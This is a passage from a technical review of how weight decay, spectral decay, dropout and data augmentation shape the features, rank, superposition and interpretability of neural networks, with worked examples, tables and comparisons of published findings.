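Pearce and colleagues trained with AdamW, an optimiser that divides each weight's gradient by a running measure of the gradient's recent size but doesn't rescale the decay. The balance between gradient and decay therefore differs from weight to weight, and AdamW doesn't minimise the training error plus a fixed squared penalty.

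Kobayashi and colleagues showed that, under simplifying assumptions, AdamW can still converge to the same solutions as a squared penalty. The equivalent penalty's strength is the decay multiplied by ε, a tiny constant that the optimiser adds to avoid dividing by zero. In their language-model experiments ε was 10⁻⁸, so a decay of 0.1 would correspond to a penalty of 10⁻⁹. Most practical training stops well before reaching such a solution, so measurements of trained networks are better evidence of weight decay's effect than this equivalence.

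### Effects on the MNIST features

In an appendix to their October 2024 paper, Pearce and colleagues varied weight decay and input noise, then measured the effective number of eigenvalues and the effective number of pixels in the top five eigenvectors. They report that weight decay reduced the number of important eigenvectors but had little effect on their pixel counts, while noise made the eigenvectors sparser and more numerous. They consider weight decay extremely useful because it can remove the long tail of unimportant eigenvalues, which leaves far fewer features to examine.

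For example, ten eigenvalues of 1 and 500 of 0.02 have an effective count of about 39. Removing the 500 small ones reduces the count to 10 and leaves the ten leading eigenvectors unchanged.

The training settings suggest why decay affects eigenvalues more than pixels. The standard set-up has a decay of 1.0, and 100 passes through the data take about 3,000 steps. If the learning rate falls gradually from 0.001 to zero, it averages about 0.0005, so over those steps a weight that receives no gradient shrinks to e^(−1.5), or 22%, of its initial value. The strength of a hidden unit is a product of three lengths, so an unused unit shrinks to about 1% of its initial strength. After 20 passes, the weight would still have 74% of its initial value and the unit 41% of its initial strength. Over 100 passes, decay can therefore nearly eliminate an unused hidden unit while leaving visible random weights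 on pixels that are dark in every training image.

AdamW may also limit how much weight decay shrinks the weights of pixels that are lit only occasionally. These weights have small gradients on average, but AdamW divides each gradient by its typical size, so the steps for these weights may be nearly as large as those for central pixels. Decay would then shrink the border weights no more than the central ones. No experiment has tested either explanation, but training the same classifier with plain gradient descent would test the one about AdamW.

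### A conflict over noise and rank

The main text of the October paper says that more input noise results in "a lower-rank eigenvalue spectrum", and cites the appendix as evidence. But the appendix contradicts this, saying that noise increases the number of important eigenvectors.

The appendix also contains an inconsistency that could explain the conflict. Its text cites the left panel of a figure for the sparsity of the eigenvectors, but the caption says that panel shows the eigenvalues. If the caption is correct and the text swaps the panels, noise may have lowered the rank after all, and weight decay may have affected the eigenvectors more than the eigenvalues.

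The appendix's version is more likely to be correct. Pearce and colleagues say in three places that weight decay lowers the rank or makes the eigenvalues sparser. Their pictures show weight disappearing from outlying pixels as noise increases, which is consistent with a falling pixel count. Under the penalties derived above, noise should also increase the number of eigenvalues and decay should reduce it. But the claim that noise increases the number of features is less well supported than the claim that it cleans up the leading ones.

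Both statements could also be true, but at different noise levels. Weak noise might remove small eigenvalues left over from the random initial weights, while strong noise might spread the remaining computation over more features. The code is public and the networks are small, so repeating the measurement would be an easy way to resolve the question.

### Does decay clean up individual features?

The two papers also differ on whether weight decay affects the eigenvectors. In their June 2024 workshop paper, Pearce and colleagues found that a decay of 0.5 visibly reduced the fine-scale noisiness of the features but also reduced accuracy, cancelling the small gain from noise. In October they reported that decay did not significantly affect the eigenvectors.

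Part of the disagreement may come from how they measured the effect. Fine graininess barely affects the effective pixel count. Four neighbouring weights of 1.2, 0.8, 1.2 and 0.8 have an effective count of 3.85, and smoothing them all to 1 raises it only to 4. Their total variation, which measures differences between neighbours, falls from 1.2 to 0. Decay could therefore make a feature look much smoother while barely changing the count that the October paper used.

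This can't be the whole explanation, because the October paper also compared pictures of the features. The networks also differed in size and in which layers received noise. A direct test would vary only the weight decay and measure both total variation and the pixel count.

### Low-rank attention layers

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, also multiply weight matrices directly. Each of their attention layers has several heads that work in parallel, copying information from relevant earlier words to the current one. In each head, the product of a query matrix and a key matrix determines which words to copy from, and the product of a value matrix and a projection matrix determines what to copy. Weight decay on these matrices should therefore favour low-rank products.

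Kobayashi and colleagues tested this prediction in several transformers trained with AdamW. They measured rank as the fraction of singular values needed to account for 95% of their sum. Stronger decay on the attention layers consistently lowered the rank of both products in a small model that had to recall pairs of symbols, a language model with 125 million parameters and an image classifier. A decay of 0.1, which developers commonly use for large models, was enough to lower the rank noticeably.

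They also varied weight decay separately in the attention layers and the MLP layers, which process each word's activations individually. The table shows the language model's test perplexity after training on 10 billion tokens (words or word fragments). Lower perplexity is better, and a perplexity of 12 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens.

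| Decay in MLP layers | No attention decay | Attention decay 0.1 | Attention decay 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 11.92 | 12.02 |
| 0.1 | 11.72 | 11.67 | 11.70 |
| 0.25 | 11.63 | 11.52 | 11.58 |

A weight decay of 0.1 in the attention layers gave slightly lower perplexity than 0 or 0.25, but the differences were at most 0.11. Decay in the MLP layers had a larger effect, reducing perplexity by about 0.4. Moderately reducing the rank of attention therefore did no harm in this model, and reducing it further raised perplexity only slightly.

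The evidence from a full-size model is less direct. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the paired matrices in Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, were almost balanced, as the theory predicts for a network trained with weight decay. This suggests that decay had enough time to act as a nuclear-norm penalty. The finding doesn't show how much decay reduced the model's rank, because there is no otherwise identical Llama 2 trained without it.

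### Penalising the singular values directly

Ordinary weight decay does not push a matrix that stands alone toward low rank. If the training error does not depend on the matrix, each step multiplies all its singular values by the same number, so their proportions never change. *Spectral Weight Decay* (Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov, 2026) instead penalises the nuclear norm of each weight matrix, which subtracts roughly the same small amount from each singular value.

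For example, if a weight matrix has singular values of 1 and 0.01 and the step size is 0.001, ten steps of ordinary decay reduce them to 0.99 and 0.0099, so the smaller value is still 1% of the larger. Ten steps of spectral decay reduce them to 0.99 and 0.

Andriianov and colleagues trained LLaMA-style language models with 124, 257 and 500 million parameters. They measured effective rank with an entropy-based formula. Like the effective count, effective rank is 1 when a single singular value dominates and highest when all are equal. In the 257-million-parameter model, a spectral decay of 0.7 made the average effective rank 2.17 times lower than it was without decay, and raised the validation loss by 1.10%.

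Low rank makes a model easier to compress, because two narrow matrices can replace one large one. A 1,000 by 1,000 matrix of rank 100 needs 200,000 numbers instead of a million. Andriianov and colleagues could compress the 500-million-parameter model by a factor of 1.89 after spectral decay, compared with 1.14 after ordinary decay, if they allowed the validation loss to rise by at most 4%.

Spectral decay also reduced memorisation. Andriianov and colleagues trained a ReLU network on 3,000 MNIST images after replacing 60% of the labels at random. Its accuracy on correctly labelled test images was 45.7% without decay, 45.8% with ordinary decay and 63.6% with spectral decay. By the factor argument, ordinary decay should also push a ReLU network somewhat towards low rank, because its layers multiply one another's weights, but here that pressure was apparently too weak to limit memorisation. The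 researchers did not examine the network's features, so it is unclear whether spectral decay would also remove the overfitting patterns at the border.

How much the loss rises also depends on the optimiser and on when spectral decay begins. Lowering the rank raised the loss much more steeply with Muon, an optimiser that adjusts each weight matrix as a whole, than with Adam. A network that has already spread its computation over many directions can't easily concentrate it into fewer. When spectral decay began only after ordinary pretraining, 1,000 steps lowered the effective rank of a 124-million-parameter model by 15.9% but raised its loss by 2.46%.

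### Weight decay and superposition

Low rank limits the number of directions a network uses, but superposition lets it represent more features than it has dimensions. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) found that weight decay can control superposition in a toy network similar to that of Elhage and colleagues. The network was trained to compress 1,000 possible features into 10 to 100 dimensions and then reconstruct them. Some features occurred more often than others.

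Liu and colleagues counted a feature as represented if its weight vector was longer than 0.5. With strong weight decay, the vectors had lengths near either 1 or 0, and the number of represented features was close to the number of dimensions. With weak decay, the network represented nearly all 1,000 features, with overlapping vectors. The researchers also tested negative decay, which pushes every vector towards length 1, and used it to produce strong superposition in their main experiments.

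Strong decay removes the rare features. A feature's weights receive a useful gradient only when the feature occurs, but they decay at every step. This resembles the threshold for products, because the toy network uses the same weights to compress and reconstruct a feature, so the feature's strength in the output is the square of its vector's length.

Dropping rare features increases the error. If a feature's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, the 39 most common of 1,000 features account for 57% of all occurrences. A network with 39 dimensions and no superposition can represent these 39 features without interference, but it can't represent the other 961. Liu and colleagues found that networks of the same size had lower error when superposition was stronger.

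They also found strong superposition in four families of openly available language models. Developers commonly train such models with a weight decay of around 0.1, so ordinary decay probably doesn't prevent superposition. The toy result shows that decay can reduce superposition, with a trade-off, in a network that only stores and reconstructs features.

Individual units can be hard to understand even when superposition is weak. Suppose two features in a layer of two units have the directions (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. These are at right angles, so the features don't interfere, but each unit responds to both. Weight decay penalises this arrangement and one feature per unit equally, because rotating the vectors leaves the sum of their squared weights unchanged. Something else, such as a nonlinearity acting on each unit, has to align the features with the units.

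Units can remain polysemantic even when a network has fewer features than units. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) describes trained networks where this happened, and suggests that training tends to find overlapping arrangements of features because these far outnumber non-overlapping ones. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also warns that polysemantic units alone are not evidence of superposition.

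### Fewer features can be harder to read

Having fewer eigenvectors saves work, but it can make one eigenvector represent several things. In their June paper, Pearce and colleagues imagined a version of MNIST in which each digit occupied only one quadrant of the image. They expected the eigenvectors to combine unrelated patterns from all four quadrants.

The penalties above show why decay might encourage this. Suppose each image consists of exactly one of four patterns of length 1, one per quadrant. A network can square the image's dot product with each pattern and add the results, or it can add the four patterns into one template and square a single dot product. Both methods give every image a score of 1, because three of the four dot products are always zero.

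| | Four separate templates | One combined template |
|---|---|---|
| Non-zero eigenvalues | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 |
| Cost under weight decay | 6 | 3.8 |
| Variance added by input noise, σ² = 0.01 | 0.041 | 0.163 |

Decay favours the combined template, which is polysemantic, while noise favours the separate ones because the combined template picks up noise from three quadrants that contain no useful information. The combined template works only if the patterns never occur together, since an image with two of them would score 4 instead of 2. Training bilinear classifiers on single-quadrant digits, some with decay and some with noise, would show whether real networks behave this way.

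The number of directions may also reflect the number of labels more than the number of visible patterns. *Task-Driven Kernel Flows* (Li and Huang, 2026) analysed an idealised network with a squared penalty on both its hidden activations and its output weights. At a stable solution, the activations span no more dimensions than the network has outputs. The only force opposing decay comes through the output weights, so any part of the activations that the outputs don't use shrinks to zero. A classifier of the ten digits built this way would use at most ten hidden directions, however many kinds of stroke the digits contain. Real networks don't penalise freely adjustable activations, so this limit need not hold for them.

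Some evidence suggests that weight decay makes information easier to extract. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports that simple linear classifiers identified the sentiment and topic of a text more accurately from the activations of language models trained with stronger decay. But a linear classifier can combine thousands of units, so its success doesn't mean that any single unit or direction is readable.

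Low rank also differs from having few non-zero weights. A 1,000 by 1,000 matrix of ones has rank 1 but a million non-zero weights. The identity matrix of the same size has the highest possible rank but only 1,000 non-zero weights, and it is easy to understand because it copies each input to its own output.

Some of the clearest gains in interpretability have come from setting individual weights to zero. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes language models trained with most of their weights fixed at zero. The parts of the network needed for simple tasks were roughly 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with a similar pretraining loss. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tests explanations of single weights by removing each weight and checking whether performance drops only on the predicted inputs. Many of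 the non-zero weights passed this test, unlike in ordinary models. Setting more weights to zero made a model of fixed size less capable, but larger models with the same number of non-zero weights were more capable and easier to interpret.

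## Why dropout gives conflicting results

Findings on dropout seem to contradict one another. Studies report that it makes units fire less often, scatters information over many units, makes representations less distributed, removes up to half of a network's features, or has no visible effect. The studies used different networks and measured different properties, so some of these findings could be compatible. The penalty that dropout adds to the training error helps to show which findings are compatible.

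### The penalty for a linear readout

Suppose a network's output is a weighted sum of hidden activations, Σwⱼhⱼ. Dropout keeps each activation with probability q and sets it to zero otherwise. Most implementations also divide the remaining activations by q, so that the average output stays the same. With q = 0.5, an activation of 1 becomes 2 half the time and 0 the other half.

Unit j contributes wⱼhⱼ to the output. With dropout, this contribution is wⱼhⱼ/q with probability q and 0 otherwise, which gives it a variance of wⱼ²hⱼ²(1 − q)/q. Dropout treats each unit independently, so the variances add up:

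average squared error with dropout = squared error without dropout + ((1 − q)/q) Σ wⱼ²hⱼ²

The factor (1 − q)/q is 1 at q = 0.5 and 0.25 at q = 0.8.

The dropout penalty depends on how the output is divided among units. If one unit supplies an output of 1 and q is 0.5, dropout adds a variance of 1. If four identical units each supply a quarter, the added variance is 4 × (1/4)² = 0.25. In general, splitting a signal equally over k identical units divides the added variance by k, so dropout favours redundancy. White noise on the input doesn't favour identical copies, because units with the same template receive the same noise.

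If all the contributions have the same sign, Σwⱼ²hⱼ² equals the squared output divided by the effective count of the contributions. Dropout penalises this sum, so for a given output it favours a high effective count, which is the opposite of sparsity.

The effect is different when contributions cancel. An output of 0 can come from two silent units or from contributions of 2 and −2. At q = 0.5, dropout adds no variance in the first case and a variance of 8 in the second. It therefore discourages one unit from correcting another. This fits the original motivation for dropout, which was to stop units from being useful only in combination with particular other units. Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014) presented the method in *Dropout* as a remedy for overfitting in large networks.

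### Why rarely lit pixels keep their weight

Researchers can also apply dropout to the input pixels. In the linear model from the section on input noise, the best weight w for a pixel with mean square m is c/m without noise, where c is the average product of the pixel and the target. Dropout adds ((1 − q)/q)mw² to the error, which changes the best weight to qc/m. If the pixels are uncorrelated, every weight shrinks by the same factor q.

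| Pixel | Mean square | Weight kept with Gaussian noise, σ² = 0.01 | Weight kept with dropout, q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central, lit in a quarter of images | 0.25 | 96% | 50% |
| Border, lit in one image in 2,000 | 0.0005 | 5% | 50% |
| Dark in every training image | 0 | 0% | 100% of its random initial weight |

Gaussian noise penalises a border weight on every image, but dropout does so only on images with ink at that pixel, because setting a dark pixel to zero changes nothing. In the earlier example of a single image with a speck of ink in one corner, Gaussian noise reduced the best weight on the corner pixel from 3 to about 0.005. Input dropout with q = 0.5 reduces it only to 1.5.

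Pixels in real images are correlated, which changes the result somewhat. A group of k pixels that are always lit together keeps k/(k + (1 − q)/q) of its weight. At q = 0.5, a stroke of 50 such pixels keeps 98%, a speck of four pixels keeps 80%, and a lone pixel keeps 50%. Dropout therefore shrinks the weights on broad strokes somewhat less than those on isolated specks. But the formula doesn't contain m, so a rare speck keeps the same fraction of its weight as a common one of the same size.

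In a classifier with two classes, rare pixels can have an even greater advantage. By the same approximation as for Gaussian noise, dropout adds about

½ × ((1 − q)/q) × p(1 − p) × Σ wⱼ²xⱼ²

to the cross-entropy loss, where p is the predicted probability of one class and the wⱼ are the weights for the difference between the two scores. As before, the factor p(1 − p) is small when the network is confident, so a rare pixel that makes the network certain whenever it is lit incurs very little penalty. This is desirable if the pixel is a reliable clue, but a coincidence in the training set can look equally reliable.

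According to *Interpreting and Boosting Dropout from a Game-Theoretic View* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020), Wager and colleagues showed in 2013 that dropout acts as an adaptive regulariser, meaning that the strength of its penalty on each weight depends on the data. Wager's team also connected dropout to AdaGrad, an optimiser that takes larger steps for weights that have received little gradient so far.

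### No visible effect in bilinear classifiers

Pearce and colleagues found that dropout had no apparent effect on the eigenvector features of their bilinear MNIST classifiers. The overfitting patterns remained even at dropout rates above 0.5 (q < 0.5). They suspect that the result might differ in larger networks or in networks with limited capacity. They reported effective counts for input noise and weight decay, but judged the effect of dropout only qualitatively.

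They also don't state which layer they applied dropout to. Dropout on the input pixels would barely penalise weights on rarely lit pixels, for the reasons above. Dropout on the hidden units would add a penalty proportional to Σuₖ²gₖ², where gₖ is the output of unit k and uₖ is its weight in a digit's score. A unit's weight on a corner pixel changes gₖ only when the corner has ink, so it doesn't affect the penalty for other images.

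The eigenvectors would also not show the redundancy that dropout encourages. Suppose a hidden unit contributes the matrix u·abᵀ to a digit's score. Four copies of the unit, each with output weight u/4, would together contribute 4 × (u/4)abᵀ, which is the same matrix. The variance that dropout adds would fall to a quarter, but every eigenvalue and eigenvector would stay the same. Dropout could therefore reorganise the hidden layer without affecting the features that Pearce and colleagues examined. Comparing the hidden units' own weight vectors with and without dropout would show whether this happened.

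This argument gives some support to their guess about capacity. If each of the ten digits needs ten eigenvectors and each eigenvector takes one hidden unit, a layer of 500 units has room for five copies of each eigenvector. A layer of 100 units has no room for duplicates, so adding any would mean losing other features, and the eigenvectors would change.

### Dropout as a penalty on interactions

*Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects* (Lengerich, Xing and Caruana, 2021) explains dropout by its effect on patterns that depend on several inputs at once. Suppose dropout keeps each input independently with probability q. A term in the network's output that is a product of k different inputs is then zero unless all k are kept, which has probability qᵏ. If the kept inputs are rescaled to preserve the term's average value, dropout adds a variance of (1/qᵏ − 1) times the square of that value.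 In the simplest case, where the target is this product, the best coefficient is multiplied by qᵏ. The table gives the values for q = 0.5 and a network with 25 inputs.

| Inputs in the product | Chance that all survive | Added variance, relative to squared value | Number of possible products |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 | 25 |
| 2 | 25% | 3 | 300 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 7 | 2,300 |
| 4 | 6.25% | 15 | 12,650 |

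(Lengerich and colleagues give 12.5% for four inputs in their text, but their formula gives 6.25%.)

A network with many inputs has far more possible high-order interactions than low-order ones, so it can easily find some that fit its training data by chance. High-order interactions are also less likely to survive dropout, which Lengerich and colleagues describe as effectively cancelling their greater number. At this dropout rate, the cancellation is only partial. On average, about 13 single inputs survive, compared with about 791 products of four inputs.

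To test the idea, Lengerich and colleagues trained networks on 1,500 examples with 25 random inputs and a target that was pure noise, so anything the networks learned was spurious. They then approximated each network with decision trees of increasing depth to measure how much of its output depended on single inputs, pairs, or larger groups. Dropout on either the inputs or the hidden units reduced the spurious effects, especially the high-order ones. Weight decay reduced them only modestly. When it was strong enough to match dropout, training became unstable, and at strengths above 0.2 the networks learned to output a constant.

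The same pressure is harmful when the interactions are real. Lengerich and colleagues added k random features to a document classification task, together with an extra class that was correct when all k features exceeded 0.5. The best dropout rate fell from 0.375 with one added feature to 0.25 with two and 0.125 with three. The best rate was zero for predicting demand for New York's rental bicycles, which depends on combinations of factors such as the hour and the day of the week.

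This account offers another reason for Pearce and colleagues' null result. A single bilinear layer without biases multiplies inputs only in pairs, so it has no higher-order interactions for dropout to remove. Dropout on its hidden units would have even less to act on, because each digit's score only adds up the units' outputs. An overfitting pattern of a few border pixels is a low-order effect, which dropout largely leaves in place.

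Zhang and colleagues found related results in larger networks. They measured the interaction between two hidden units as the change in one unit's contribution when the other is set to zero, averaged over many choices of which other units are present. Dropout at a rate of 0.5 weakened these interactions in AlexNet and three VGG networks, which are convolutional networks, trained on CIFAR-10 photographs. In a separate experiment, they gave 5% of training images random wrong labels and trained networks until the networks fitted those labels too. On MNIST, interactions between parts of the image were about 68% stronger for the mislabelled images than for ordinary ones.

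Zhang and colleagues also report that dropout suppressed low-order interactions. This seems to conflict with the account by Lengerich and colleagues because the two teams define order differently. Lengerich and colleagues count the inputs that interact, whereas Zhang and colleagues always measure the interaction between two units and use "order" for the number of other units present. A low-order interaction in their sense is a pairwise interaction measured with few other units present, which dropout should weaken under either account.

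Weaker interactions didn't consistently improve accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues trained on a tenth of CIFAR-10, dropout raised AlexNet's accuracy from 66.2% to 67.5% but lowered VGG-11's from 61.9% to 60.9%.

### Sparser activations in autoencoders

The earliest finding about dropout's effect on features is that hidden units fire less often. Hinton and colleagues described this as a side effect in 2012, according to Park, Park and colleagues (2017), who re-examined it in *Adversarial Dropout for Supervised and Semi-Supervised Learning*. They trained autoencoders with 256 ReLU units on MNIST and recorded their hidden activations for 1,000 test images. With dropout at a rate of 0.5 on both the input and the hidden layer, more activations were near zero than without dropout.

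The dropout penalty can favour both sparse activity and spreading a signal over many units, because an autoencoder has to produce hundreds of outputs, most of which should be dark for any one digit. A dark pixel incurs the smallest penalty when no active unit has weight on it. A broad template that brightens the whole image needs other units to cancel the excess, and dropout penalises this cancellation. The units that draw a stroke can still be redundant. This reasoning suggests that dropout favours small, local templates that are off for most digits, with several units covering each stroke.

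Park and colleagues attribute some of the extra zeros under dropout to dead units, which makes that part of the sparsity less useful. The network trained with dropout had many dead filters, meaning blank templates that may have belonged to dead units. Their own variant of dropout, which drops the units whose removal does most damage, produced fewer dead filters and even more zero activations, so sparse activations don't depend on units dying. They present these results as pictures and histograms, so it is unclear what share of the sparsity under ordinary dropout came from dead units.

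### Redundancy and polysemantic units

*Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory* (Marshall and Kirchner, 2024) treats a network as a series of noisy channels. If each layer erases a fraction D of its units and the network has no redundancy, the information that survives N layers is proportional to (1 − D)ᴺ. If each of four layers erases half its units, 6.25% of the information survives. A network that stores information redundantly can correct the erasures after each layer, so the surviving fraction can stay at 1 − D, or 50% in this example.

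One study looked for redundancy in a deep autoencoder trained on photographs. It identified the independent directions in which a layer's activations vary and ranked them by variance. A sign of redundancy is that a few directions account for most of the variance, because the layer is then using only a small part of its available space. The variance of the nth direction was roughly proportional to nᵅ, with a negative exponent α. In a layer with 1,000 directions, the top ten hold 8% of the variance if α is −0.5 and 39% if it is −1. Higher dropout rates generally made α more negative, which concentrated the variance in fewer directions and so increased the spectral sparsity of the activations.

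Marshall and Kirchner also argue that redundancy discourages units with a single meaning. They measured redundancy but didn't count polysemantic units, and redundancy doesn't require polysemantic units. A layer can represent features A and B with two units dedicated to each, or with four units that all respond to both. The table compares the variance that dropout adds to linear readouts of A and B when A is 1, B is 0 and q is 0.5.

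| What the four units compute | Variance in readout of A | Variance in readout of B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, B, B | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A + B, A + B, A − B, A − B | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The totals are equal, so in this example the penalty doesn't favour either arrangement.

Dropout can favour units that mix features when a layer is short of units. Suppose a layer must pass on two positive numbers, a and b, even if any one unit drops to zero. It needs four units if each holds only a or b, but three are enough if they hold a, b and a + b, because a later layer can recover the missing number by addition or subtraction. The unit that holds a + b is polysemantic. Whether dropout produces such units may therefore depend on how much spare capacity the layer has and whether later layers can learn to recover the missing number.

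Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) measured individual units most directly, in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. They trained AlexNet to recognise 365 kinds of scene and removed one unit at a time. Each unit is a channel, which is one filter applied across the whole image. Removing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 15 percentage points on bedrooms and 23 on youth hostels. They then trained a version with 50% dropout on the channels of the last convolutional layer. The original network already had dropout in two later layers, so the comparison shows the effect of adding it to one more layer.

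The added dropout reduced accuracy by 2%. Removing any single unit from the layer then lowered accuracy on individual classes much less than before, and Zhou and colleagues concluded that dropout had spread the information about each class over all the units. This test can't distinguish copying the same feature into several units from mixing several features within each unit. If a network has four perfect bed detectors, removing one does little harm, although all four are easy to understand.

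A second test gives better evidence of mixing. Zhou and colleagues used NetDissect to count the interpretable units, meaning those that match a labelled concept. The number fell greatly, which copying alone needn't cause, because four copies of a bed detector would count as four interpretable units. Many units had therefore stopped matching any labelled concept, though the count doesn't show whether they had become polysemantic or had learned a single pattern missing from NetDissect's list. In the layer below, removing single units did more damage to individual classes than before, so some of the specialisation may have moved there.

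### How a redundant code can be less distributed

Reing, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2025) seem to report the opposite in *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy*. They recorded which units in a hidden layer of an MNIST classifier were on or off, and searched for groups of units whose joint state best predicted the output. For example, if the output depends on whether units 3 and 8 agree, neither unit is informative alone, but the method should find the pair. At higher dropout rates, the groups were smaller and more units were redundant. Reing and colleagues describe the resulting representation as much less distributed.

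The conflict with Zhou and colleagues comes mostly from two meanings of "distributed". It can mean that information is available in many places, or that it can be read only by combining many units. A layer with 20 copies of one detector is highly distributed in the first sense and not at all in the second. Dropout favours copies and penalises dependence on particular combinations, so it should increase the first kind of distribution and reduce the second. The smaller groups are also consistent with the weaker interactions that Lengerich and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues found. However, Reing and colleagues show their dropout results only as plots for a single type of network, so the size of the effect is hard to judge.

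### Fewer effective features on parity tasks

Redundancy uses up units, so it could leave room for fewer features. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) tested how dropout affects the number of features in networks with one hidden layer of 16 to 128 ReLU units. Each network learned three tasks at once. Each input contained four bits for each task and a code that selected one task. The correct answer was whether the selected task's four bits contained an odd or even number of ones (their parity).

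To count features, they trained a sparse autoencoder on the hidden activations. This is an autoencoder with more units than its input, and a penalty that keeps most of those units at zero for any one example. They calculated each learned feature's share pᵢ of the total activation, then combined the shares into one number:

effective features = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Four features with equal shares of the activation count as 4. If one feature has 70% and the other three have 10% each, they count as about 2.6. Their measure of superposition is the number of effective features divided by the number of hidden units. Copying a feature across several units doesn't raise this measure, because a feature that activates four units together is still one direction in the layer.

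As Bereska and colleagues raised the dropout rate from 0 to 0.9, the number of effective features fell steadily, by up to 50%. The drop was sharp in narrow networks and smaller in wide ones. The researchers suggest that dropout forces each feature to occupy several units, so the network loses its less essential features. They relate this to the account in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022), in which features compete for capacity, the fraction of a dimension that each one takes up.

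The result doesn't contradict Marshall and Kirchner's argument, because units can be polysemantic without superposition, as in the layer that computes A + B and A − B. Dropout could make more units polysemantic while reducing superposition.

Accuracy also fell as the dropout rate rose, which allows a simpler explanation. Some networks may have had fewer features because they had failed to learn part of the task. Parity is an especially unfavourable case for dropout. Even for two bits, a ReLU network needs units that cancel each other, for instance

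parity = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2 ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

When both bits are 1, the two terms contribute 2 and −2. At q = 0.5, dropout adds a variance of 8 to an output that should be 0. Reducing the variance to 0.1 would take 80 copies of each unit, or 160 units for a single pair of bits. A network with 16 units must compute the output differently or make errors.

One could separate the explanations by comparing networks that reach the same accuracy with different dropout rates. If the number of effective features still falls, redundancy is the more likely cause. It would also help to use a task without parity, such as classifying digits or photographs, which networks can do reasonably well by adding up evidence. Bereska and colleagues describe their finding as preliminary.

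### Disagreements that remain

It is still unclear whether dropout makes individual units easier or harder to understand. Zhou and colleagues found that with dropout, fewer units in their scene classifier matched a recognisable concept. The smaller groups that Reing and colleagues found suggest that single units in their MNIST classifier became more informative, although a unit can be informative about a digit without having one clear meaning. The networks differ in size, task and type of layer, any of which could explain the conflicting results. A difference in spare capacity is a plausible explanation, since a scene classifier has to represent many more patterns than a digit classifier.

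A bilinear MNIST classifier would be a good test case because researchers can examine its hidden units and eigenvectors separately. They could train networks with 20 to 1,000 hidden units at several dropout rates, then count near-copies among the hidden units and compare the leading eigenvectors. The penalty implies that wide networks will gain near-copies while their eigenvectors stay the same, and that narrow networks will lose some of their weaker eigenvectors. Weights on rarely lit pixels should survive in both.

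These studies provide little evidence about how dropout affects transformers. Marshall and Kirchner analysed the activations of a large language model, and Reing and colleagues searched for important groups of units in RoBERTa, a language model fine-tuned to classify emotions. Neither team compared versions of its language model trained with different amounts of dropout. In RoBERTa, changing at least one of the important groups changed the classification in 32.4% of cases, and the effect of changing a single unit differed from that of changing its whole group in only 0.96%. The groups therefore rarely had effects beyond those of their individual units, but without such a comparison, one can't attribute this to dropout.

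## How translation, rotation and blur smooth features

Translation, rotation and blur tend to make a network's templates smoother. Unlike dropout and white noise, which alter an image without regard to its shape, they produce another plausible picture of the same digit. For a single layer, one mathematical identity explains most of the smoothing.

### Moving the image or moving the template

A matrix T can represent any of these changes, because each new pixel is a weighted sum of the old ones. For a template w and an image x,

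w · (Tx) = (Tᵀw) · x

where Tᵀ is the transpose of T. If T shifts the image, Tᵀ shifts the template back by the same distance. If T rotates the image, Tᵀ rotates the template back by the same angle, apart from small errors in fitting the result to the pixel grid. Comparing a template with a transformed image therefore gives the same number as comparing the inversely transformed template with the original image.

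For example, the image (1, 0, 0, 0) becomes (0, 1, 0, 0) when it moves one pixel to the right, and its dot product with the template (5, 2, 0, 0) is then 2. Moving the template one pixel to the left instead gives (2, 0, 0, 0), whose dot product with the original image is also 2.

Blur is a partial exception because nothing can fully reverse it. The transpose of a symmetric blur is the same blur, so a template's response to a blurred image equals the blurred template's response to the original image.

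Over many random shifts, the template's average response is w̄ · x, where w̄ is the average of the shifted templates. Karantzas, Besier and colleagues (2022) use this identity in *Understanding robustness and generalization of artificial neural networks through Fourier masks* to predict how augmentation changes the spatial frequencies a network relies on. They stress that the argument concerns a single layer.

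The identity describes a fixed template, but training also changes the template. In the linear model with squared error, the best template is M⁻¹c, where M holds the average products of pairs of pixels and c holds the average product of each pixel with the target. Random shifts replace c with its average over the shifts. If the average product of two pixels depends only on their relative position, the shifts leave M unchanged (ignoring the edges of the image), and the best template becomes the old one averaged over the shifts. MNIST images don't meet this condition because their borders are mostly dark, so the rule is only a rough guide for them.

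### Shifts

Suppose the best template without augmentation is a vertical bar 3 pixels wide, and training then shifts each image up to 7 pixels left or right. Averaging the bar over the 15 possible positions gives a band 17 pixels wide. In the middle 13 columns, 3 of the 15 copies overlap, so the weight is 3/15, or 0.2, of the original height. On each side, the weight falls to zero in steps of 1/15.

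The new template is smoother and much less sparse. Along one row, the effective count rises from 3 to about 16. Total variation falls from 2 to 0.4. This is partly because the weights are smaller, but total variation still falls by about half when both templates have the same length.

The same averaging weakens fine waves more than broad ones. If a wave repeats f times per pixel, averaging it over n neighbouring positions multiplies its strength by

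sin(πnf) / (n sin(πf))

Karantzas and colleagues derived the form for continuous shifts, which is the sinc function. The table gives the share of a wave's strength that remains, ignoring sign, for a row of 28 pixels. The last column gives this share for Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 1 pixel.

| Repeats across the row | Shifts of up to 2 pixels | Shifts of up to 7 pixels | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
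| 1 | 95% | 59% | 98% |
| 2 | 81% | 7% | 90% |
| 5 | 12% | 11% | 53% |
| 14 | 20% | 7% | 1% |

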